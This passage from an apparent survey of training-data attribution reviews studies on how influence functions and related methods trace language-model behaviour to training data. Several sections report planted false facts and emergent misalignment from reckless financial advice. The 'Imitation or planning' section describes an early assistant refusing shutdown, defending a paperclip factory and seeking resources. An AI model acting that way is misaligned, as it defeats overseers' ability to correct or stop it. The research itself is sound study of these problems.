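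Activation similarity has an advantage in such tests, because the right answer is by definition a similar example. It would also pick an equally similar text that the model had never trained on, so its success isn't evidence that the examples it picks influenced the model. Li and colleagues checked this for the category task by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The examples selected by activation similarity produced better models on two of the three datasets, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

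Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. The first is that when the Hessian has low rank, its damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, so the curvature correction does almost nothing. This would explain why LiSSA and the gradient dot product gave such similar results. But $I/\lambda$ is a good approximation only if all directions count equally, and training gradients lie mainly in directions of high curvature, where it is poor. With a damping of 0.1, the correct multiplier along a direction of curvature 1 is 0.91, whereas $I/\lambda$ gives 10. Heavy damping or stopping LiSSA too early would also produce similar results from the two methods.

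Their second explanation is that nobody can tell whether a fine-tuned model has converged. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while activation similarity remained highly accurate.

The third is that changes in parameters need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data destroyed its safety training. This doesn't count against the influence formula, which multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of the measured quantity, so two shifts of equal length can have very different effects if they point in different directions.

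The experiments are good evidence against using unnormalised gradient scores to search fine-tuning data. They don't settle how well influence functions can work, because Li and colleagues tested neither EK-FAC nor normalised scores.

### DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on three practical tasks. The first was choosing data for further training. They used each method to pick 100,000 of a million text sequences, trained a partly pretrained billion-parameter model on them for 200 steps, and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. When the model had been pretrained for 30,000 steps, random data gave 49.8%, gradient similarity and BM25 both gave 50.3%, and a classifier that rates how educational a text is gave 50.6%. These gains are small, though larger than the variation of about 0.1 points between seeds. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation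 as random selection.

When the methods were used to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient similarity did no better than random selection on any of three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. EK-FAC had an average precision of 0.57 and 0.61 on two models with about a billion parameters. Both figures fell by almost half when Jiao and colleagues added examples of an assistant refusing unsafe requests. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style but train the opposite behaviour. The score of Wildguard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed and was above 0.8 in both cases.

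These searches used reference answers from the datasets as queries. When Jiao and colleagues used a model's own unsafe replies instead, EK-FAC's average precision fell from 0.50 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.00 to 0.007 on another, about what a random order would score. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. This is a serious weakness because someone investigating a model usually starts from what it wrote.

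For the third task, they planted false facts by consistently replacing one name with another, such as Microsoft with Google. They ranked the training examples for queries on which the fine-tuned model always gave the false answer, removed the top ten for each name and retrained. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model show that finding the planted examples is not the same as changing the model's behaviour.

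| Method | Share of planted examples in the top 50 | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 27% |
| Activation similarity | 63% | 20% |
| Gradient dot product | 23% | 33% |
| Gradient similarity | 63% | 1% |
| LESS | 49% | 23% |

Activation similarity and gradient similarity found equally many planted examples, but removing the examples ranked highest by gradient similarity nearly eliminated the false answers. Gradient similarity is the normalised gradient dot product, so normalisation accounts for the whole difference between their results. The table has no row for random removal, so some of the drop in false answers in each case may come from retraining alone.

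The unsafe examples gave a similar result. On the 8-billion-parameter model, activation similarity found them almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.99 compared with 0.63 for LESS. Yet when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained, the model trained without LESS's choices was the safer one on all three datasets. But these measurements are noisy. On one dataset, removing the examples chosen by activation similarity seemed to raise the rate of unsafe replies from 60% to 74%.

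### Grammar and facts learned in pretraining

A recovery test is more convincing if the known examples demonstrably taught the model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built this check into a test on pretraining data:

1. Choose a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
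3. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Check whether influence scores from the first model rank the separated sentences highly for those items.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels influence that the two sentences share. To save computation, they scored about 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

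The table gives the best result from any influence method for the largest grammar model and for the fact models. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the construction or, for facts, mention both things the fact connects.

| Construction or fact | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" (word order in questions) | up to 51% |
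| "not … anymore" (words that need a negative) | up to 51% |
| "hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent method. It did best on all four constructions and came close to the best method, TrackStar, on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 found reflexive sentences every time, because the words "himself" and "herself" identify them, but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other items.

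The 86% should be treated with some caution because, at this scale, the model trained without the "there" sentences still got most of the test pairs right, so relatively few pairs depended on them. Removing training sentences had a clearer effect on words that need a negative, where accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Facts were difficult to test even before attribution started, because removing all the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. This left 52 usable facts for the mixed corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. Some answers improved after the removal. For instance, without sentences about Warsaw, the model was less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

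Many of the sentences counted as errors were related to the query. For reflexives, a model can also learn to match a pronoun to its subject from a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two relevant names. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a city and a date, probably because of the method itself. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which favours a name that makes up most of a short text.

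They used one seed for each model and did not retrain without the sentences that the influence methods ranked highest. Their results therefore show how well the methods recover relevant text, but not how much the highest-ranked sentences changed the model.

### Removing indirect evidence

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested such predictions by retraining language models. The study aimed to find which sentences teach a model a grammatical rule without directly illustrating it. It trained five models from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC with normalised scores to rank every sentence for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. It measured a smooth loss based on how strongly the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each test pair.

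For each phenomenon, they set aside sentences that directly illustrate the rule. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the data) and retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order. For the main comparison, they instead removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. They measured accuracy on test pairs not used for the ranking.

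Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. The damage was specific to each phenomenon, since removing the sentences selected for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

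This is the clearest evidence among these studies that influence scores can pick out pretraining text that matters. It also changes how we should interpret recovery tests. For the median phenomenon, only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences directly illustrated it. The ranking would have failed a recovery test that counted only those sentences, even though the others had a real effect.

The experiment compares one group at the top of the ranking with a random group, so it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret their scores through the PBRF. The largest drops also tended to occur for phenomena that the models had barely learned. In those cases, removing the sentences may have changed how the models handled the test's sentence templates more than it changed their grasp of grammar.

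### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

The sign of an influence score also predicts the direction in which a behaviour will change. Doubling the weight of a helpful example should strengthen the behaviour and deleting the example should weaken it, while harmful examples should have the opposite effects. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all four predictions by fine-tuning language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

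They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Using EK-FAC and 300 example queries, they selected the 2.5% of the fine-tuning data ranked most helpful to this behaviour and the 2.5% ranked most harmful. They then retrained the model with the selected examples deleted or doubled, always in the same data order, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

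The effects were weak and unstable, and some went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent trend. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers as refusals, the behaviour became clearly stronger. It became weaker when they rewrote the answers so that they complied. Both changes usually had a larger effect when made to the selected examples than to random ones.

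They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using one 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change from ordinary fine-tuning in percentage points, averaged over five safety benchmarks. A positive number means safer behaviour.

| Change to the selected examples | Ranked helpful | Ranked harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Deleted | −1.3 | −0.7 | −3.3 |
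| Rewritten to refuse | +4.4 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten to comply | −35.0 | −25.6 | −25.6 |

Doubling the helpful examples and deleting the harmful ones should both have raised the score, but both lowered it. However, every change in the first two rows lowered the score, including changes to random examples, and deleting random examples lowered it most. So the ordinary run may have scored unusually well by chance. With this much variation, effects of one or two points are too small to interpret.

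Luo and colleagues argue that earlier negative results, including those of Li and colleagues, didn't separate whether the method selects useful examples from whether changing their weight is an effective way to use them. Their rewriting results suggest that the selection is useful. These results don't show that the method correctly predicts the effect of changing weights, because a rewritten example has a new gradient. But when Luo and colleagues recalculated the examples' influence with the new answers, the scores shifted towards the intended behaviour. The formula may therefore give the right direction of change when the change in training signal is large enough to stand out.

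In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a similar failure in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and looked for the examples responsible for seven habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the data with EK-FAC, with methods based on activations, and with another language model acting as judge. Except for refusals, removing the top 10% or 25% rarely reduced a habit more than removing random examples did. This was true even of telling users that their feelings are valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

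They also tested the methods on a planted source of bad behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless ones. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Method | Planted examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
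| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the planted examples than chance would, but removing the examples it selected helped little more than removing examples at random. The activation-shift method removed slightly fewer of the planted examples but halved the rate of bad replies. Either it found the examples that mattered most, or the difference is due to variation between training runs.

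### Why the results differ

The most successful removal test and the least successful ones changed about the same share of the data, 2.5% in both *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* and *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, so the size of the change can't be the main reason their results differed. It may still have added to the errors, because neither change is infinitesimal.

A more important difference is what the model had learned beforehand. Models trained from scratch on Wikipedia learned all their grammar from it. A fine-tuned model has already been trained on a vast amount of other text, and fine-tuning may only bring out habits it already has. Rosser and Lee found some support for this. When they fine-tuned their model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, most of the seven habits still appeared. If thousands of unrelated examples can each bring out the same habit, no small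 group is responsible for it, and even a perfect attribution method would find nothing worth removing.

Attribution is still possible in fine-tuning. In DATE-LM, removing ten examples per name nearly eliminated the planted facts, because nothing else in the training data supported them. Attribution probably works better when a behaviour depends heavily on a small set of examples. Planted behaviours do so more often than natural ones, so success on planted data can overstate how well attribution works in general.

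The choice of method explains some of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues used scores that large gradients can dominate, whereas the successful experiment on grammar used normalised scores. In DATE-LM, normalised scores usually did better for unsafe examples and facts. Better curvature estimates helped in the pretraining study by Sindlinger and colleagues, where K-FAC clearly beat gradient similarity. However, EK-FAC did not prevent the failures in the two studies of habits.

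The studies also measure behaviour differently. The grammar experiments compare the probabilities of two fixed sentences, and the influence scores are derivatives of almost the same quantity. In the fine-tuning experiments on abstention, the scores concern the average log-probability of sample replies, but the test is whether the model declines to answer when it generates its own text. The log-probability could rise as predicted without changing what the model writes. Recording both in a removal experiment would show whether the formula's prediction of the log-probability was wrong or the log-probability was a poor measure of abstention.

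Noise makes these results harder to judge. Basu and colleagues found that further training of image networks changed the loss substantially even when no examples were removed. A one-point effect in a single run is hard to distinguish from such variation, unlike a 12-point effect that recurs in five models. A weak result in a fine-tuning study may therefore mean either that the prediction was wrong or that the experiment was too small to test it.

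## What the estimates have been used to find in large language models

Retraining a large language model takes so much compute that researchers have based most of their findings about pretraining on influence scores alone. Fine-tuning takes much less, so they have checked more of their findings about fine-tuning by training again.

### Influence spread over many sequences

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They measured the log-probability of a completion, such as an AI assistant's reply, so a positive score here means that giving a training sequence more weight should make the completion more likely. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence should raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

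For eight queries on the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. A reply of several sentences contains much more than 1 nat of information, so it probably depended on a great many sequences. But on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In its summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence.

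The highest scores roughly followed a power law, with the number of sequences scoring near $x$ proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. For the query about refusing to be shut down, $\alpha$ was 2.28. The number of sequences above a threshold $x$ then falls as $x^{-1.28}$, so doubling the threshold leaves about 41% of them. If this pattern continued, the top sequence found by searching ten times as much text would typically be about six times as influential. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

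They also looked for signs that the assistant was copying its training data, using sequences that shared many words with the reply, where copying should be easiest to spot. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of a copied sentence. To check that the method could detect copying, they used six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address. The top sequences always contained the passage itself. This is a useful check, but famous passages appear many times in a web corpus, and a partial search could easily miss a text that appears only once.

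### More abstract matches in larger models

The most influential sequences for the smallest model often shared only a few words with the query, while those for the largest model were more often related to it in meaning.

| Query | A top sequence, 810 million parameters | A top sequence, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down | Coalition politics, with the words "continue existing" | A ship's computer asks why its crew has to leave |
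| A word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute over clips in a lift accident | A calculation of the average number of friends |
| A joke that Justin Bieber runs Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, whom the joke mentions | A spoof about Brexit dividing an island |
| Search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same search algorithm in Java |

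Influence also crossed between languages more strongly in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two English queries, then measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. In the smallest model, the sequences had almost no influence on the translations.

These examples probably make the matches look better than they were. For some queries, the published example was the second- or third-ranked sequence. Grosse and colleagues also skipped sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because those sequences often looked irrelevant, and they don't know whether such scores are errors. However, crowdworkers who saw only the queries and the sequences judged most of the top results relevant. For simple factual queries, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the necessary information.

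The trend with model size was not confirmed by retraining, and Grosse and colleagues compared the estimates with the PBRF only for their smallest language model, so the estimates' accuracy might change as models grow. LoRIF was tested on a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but not to find out what kinds of text were influential.

### Layers and word order

EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so an influence score is the sum of each layer's contribution. Over 50 queries, the lower, middle and upper layers of the 52-billion-parameter model contributed about equally on average, but individual queries varied. Influence was mostly in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

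Grosse and colleagues then ranked sequences by their influence in one third of the layers at a time. For a query completed by "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper thirds contained that phrase. The top sequence for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending but did not contain the phrase. Earlier researchers often used only the last layer to save computation, which would miss many of these more abstract matches. But dividing influence among layers relies on EK-FAC's assumption that the layers are independent, and this assumption noticeably reduced accuracy in the small networks that Hong and colleagues tested.

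Word order within a sequence had a surprisingly large effect on estimated influence. Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about invented subjects, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and calculated how much training on each one would help a model complete that example with the name. Paraphrases scored highly as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the score was much lower, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

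Translation showed the same asymmetry. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential training sequences also put the English before the Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order reduced the influence at least tenfold. In the one example they print in full, the score fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

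They suggest this happens because a model processes words it has already read starting from its lower layers, but forms its detailed predictions in the upper ones. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers represent the name, but predicting the name requires a change in the upper layers, which that sentence doesn't directly provide.

Influence scores describe small adjustments to a finished model, so a model might still learn to reverse a fact over a full training run. Later in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning language models on invented facts. The models generally failed to answer questions that reversed the order of those facts, which supports the pattern in the scores.

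### Imitation or planning

The shutdown reply was one of three in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant acted like a misaligned AI. In another, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and to defend its factory against attempts to stop it. In the third, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources.

For the shutdown reply, the 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences were mostly science fiction about lifelike AIs, often ones that wanted to survive. One exception was a story about a man close to death in a desert. For the other two replies, almost all the top sequences were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. None contained sentences nearly identical to those in the replies.

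Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training data at an abstract level. They consider their results only weak evidence against the possibility that it was planning to achieve goals of its own, because if a model learned to plan from a vast number of texts, each would have only a little influence and none would stand out at the top of a ranking.

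The scores come from models that had only been pretrained, so they cannot show why the fine-tuned assistant gave such replies. Testing the explanation would require pretraining a model without the science fiction and the articles on AI risk, then fine-tuning it in the same way.

### Procedures in mathematical reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues asked whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data or by applying a general method (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each, they used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. For the mathematical questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger solved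 linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line between two points.

If a model retrieves an answer, a document containing that answer should be highly influential. Ruis and colleagues looked for each question's answer in the 500 most influential documents for that question. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found answers only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

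The answers to many of the reasoning steps were in the data but did not rank highly. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found an answer to at least one step in documents outside the top 500. Documents explaining the method for the slope questions, either as a formula or as code, did rank highly. They appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

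Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same mathematical type. This correlation appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most pairs of factual questions. Either a shared procedure or a shared layout could explain the correlation, since queries with similar gradients produce similar rankings. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They still attribute some of the original correlation to how the steps were formatted.

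Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, per nat of information in the answer, and their influence on mathematical answers varied less between questions. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason. With the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, which suggests the opposite. They say this could be because models need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but that noise might also explain it.

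Text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange was about ten times as common among the most influential documents for reasoning as in the pretraining data, and other sources of code were about twice as common. Both were also common among the most negatively influential documents, so the scores do not support simply adding more code.

Ruis and colleagues tested the method by retraining, but only in a separate fine-tuning experiment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks, then removed the most influential examples and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or those with the most similar gradients. The findings about pretraining are based only on the scores, which were computed for a sample of the data. If the models relied on rare documents outside that sample, the comparison between facts and reasoning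 could be misleading. Ruis and colleagues consider such reliance unlikely for arithmetic this simple.

### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

Even for factual questions, many influential documents did not contain the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* examines why, using 5,415 facts and an 8-billion-parameter model. For each method, the researchers checked whether any of its top ten passages from the pretraining corpus stated the fact. They also measured the tail-patch score, which here is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer after one extra training step on a single passage.

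| Method | Facts stated in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word overlap) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Text searches were better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages had a larger effect. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences TrackStar selected raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences labelled as stating the fact.

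This advantage partly reflects the test, because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients and the test takes a gradient step. Still, a passage can help a model produce a fact without stating it. A model can guess that a person with an Ethiopian name died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage for one such query was about a different man with the same first name. For a question about a writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. About 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

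The model may also have learned the fact so well from a passage that training on the passage again would add little. The slope of the loss with respect to a correct token's raw score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, the slope shrinks fiftyfold. TrackStar's normalisation corrects for a small gradient overall, but tokens the model already predicts well still count for little compared with the other tokens in the same passage. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the top passages were less likely to state the fact when it was among the most common than when it was moderately common.

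Some results were noise, such as an advertisement for a comedy podcast that ranked first for a question about where Cadillac was founded. The proportion of passages stating the fact rose with model size and with further training. Influence and evidence may therefore overlap more in better models, though nobody retrained these models without the passages to check their influence.

### Concept directions and emergent misalignment

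All these searches start from particular texts, so the rankings can reflect wording unrelated to the behaviour of interest. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measure a concept inside the model. They represent it as a direction in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret.

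The influence formula can be applied to a concept represented inside the model, because the measured quantity can be any differentiable function of the parameters. Let $a(\theta,x)$ be the activations at one layer on a text $x$, and let $v$ be the direction that represents the concept in those activations. We can measure $f(\theta)=v^\top a(\theta,x)$, which is large when the concept is strongly active. The formula then predicts how much more active the concept would be on $x$ if a training example had more weight.

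This approach is well suited to studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. A harmful answer about an unrelated subject shares little wording with the examples that caused it, but a direction for harmful behaviour could connect them.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment benchmarks and real post-training datasets, and report that it performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. They also show that simpler probe-based methods approximate Concept Influence, perform about as well, and are more than ten times as fast.

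Matching ordinary influence functions may not be enough in practice. In Rosser and Lee's retraining test with reckless financial advice, EK-FAC did little better than random removal, while methods based on activations did much better. This supports using a model's internal representations. The language model judge did best, but reckless advice is easy to recognise, and attribution would be more useful when the responsible examples look harmless.

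### Choosing training data by its predicted effect

Influence scores can also help developers choose data for the next model. Retraining tests these choices directly, because the aim is to train a better model. Simple selection by influence has had mixed results. In DATE-LM, for example, selecting data by gradient similarity gave small gains over random data in one setting and none in another.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, adjust the data weights repeatedly instead of selecting examples once. They start with a small, high-quality target dataset and repeat three steps:

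1. Train the model with the current weights.
2. Differentiate the loss on the target data through the training run, which gives a metagradient for every data weight.
3. Lower the weights of examples that raise the target loss, raise the weights of those that reduce it, and set any negative weight to zero.

In the toy model that summarises the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by their weighted mean, weights of 1 give a mean of 3 and a loss of 0.5 on a target of 4. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three weights are 2/3, 1/3 and −1. A step of size 0.3 against these derivatives changes the weights to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, which raises the mean to 3.47 and lowers the loss to 0.14. The next step starts from these weights, with the derivatives recomputed.

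Differentiating through an entire run for every adjustment takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues usually divide the run into 10 or 20 segments and update the weights after each one. Segments of about one update significantly reduced performance.

They tested the method on reward models, which score a language model's replies. A reward model learns from pairs of replies in which a person preferred one. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the preferred reply and the other reply, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model that gives every reply the same score has a loss of 0.693.

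In one experiment, the training data were about 155,000 preferences from users of Arena, a site where people compare language models. The target data were about 6,800 preferences on science, mathematics and coding questions. Ordinary training gave a test loss of 0.663, barely better than guessing, and training with the learned weights lowered it to 0.557. In a separate comparison, weighting gave a loss of 0.578, and the best selection method, TRAK, gave 0.619. TracIn and influence functions did worse than TRAK, and when they kept only a small part of the data, they tended to select long replies.

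Reserving 250 target pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest also gave a lower test loss than ordinary training on the full set. This held however many target pairs were available.

The measured quantity can be one that is hard to train on directly. Driss and colleagues wanted their reward model to rank language models in the same order as human preferences. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human ranking, and training directly on a smooth version of that correlation gave 0.33. When they kept the ordinary loss but weighted the training examples to improve the ranking, the correlation rose to 0.63. Across nine other splits of the data, the median correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

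Learning the weights takes several training runs, but developers can reuse them. Weights learned with a model of 500 million parameters also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Driss and colleagues trained a simple function, with only 4,609 parameters, that predicts an example's weight from its text embeddings. The function worked on new examples, so developers can apply it to a larger dataset without calculating more metagradients.

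Training with the learned weights confirmed that the weighting works as a whole, but it did not confirm that each example's score is accurate. The method can work despite some errors because it recalculates the slopes after making small changes, whereas selecting examples in a single step uses one set of slopes to predict a much larger change.

These results concern fine-tuning, and choosing pretraining data may be harder. Matlin and colleagues argue that the examples that contributed most are not necessarily the most useful to add next. A document that helped a model learn a skill may be redundant once the model has that skill, and another may become useful only after the model has learned something else. They therefore recommend using attribution to find general properties of useful data, then testing them on new data.

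In Coalson's work on toxicity, penalising about 2% of the training tokens made models much less toxic. Retraining confirmed that tokens selected with a model of 160 million parameters also worked for models with up to 1 billion. But all the models used the same corpus, so the result may not carry over to other data. A classifier for toxic words that takes little computation might also do as well. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing attribution with such simpler methods using the same total computation, including that needed to calculate the scores. Driss and colleagues compared computation in this way for reward models, but only against other attribution methods and single-step differentiation.
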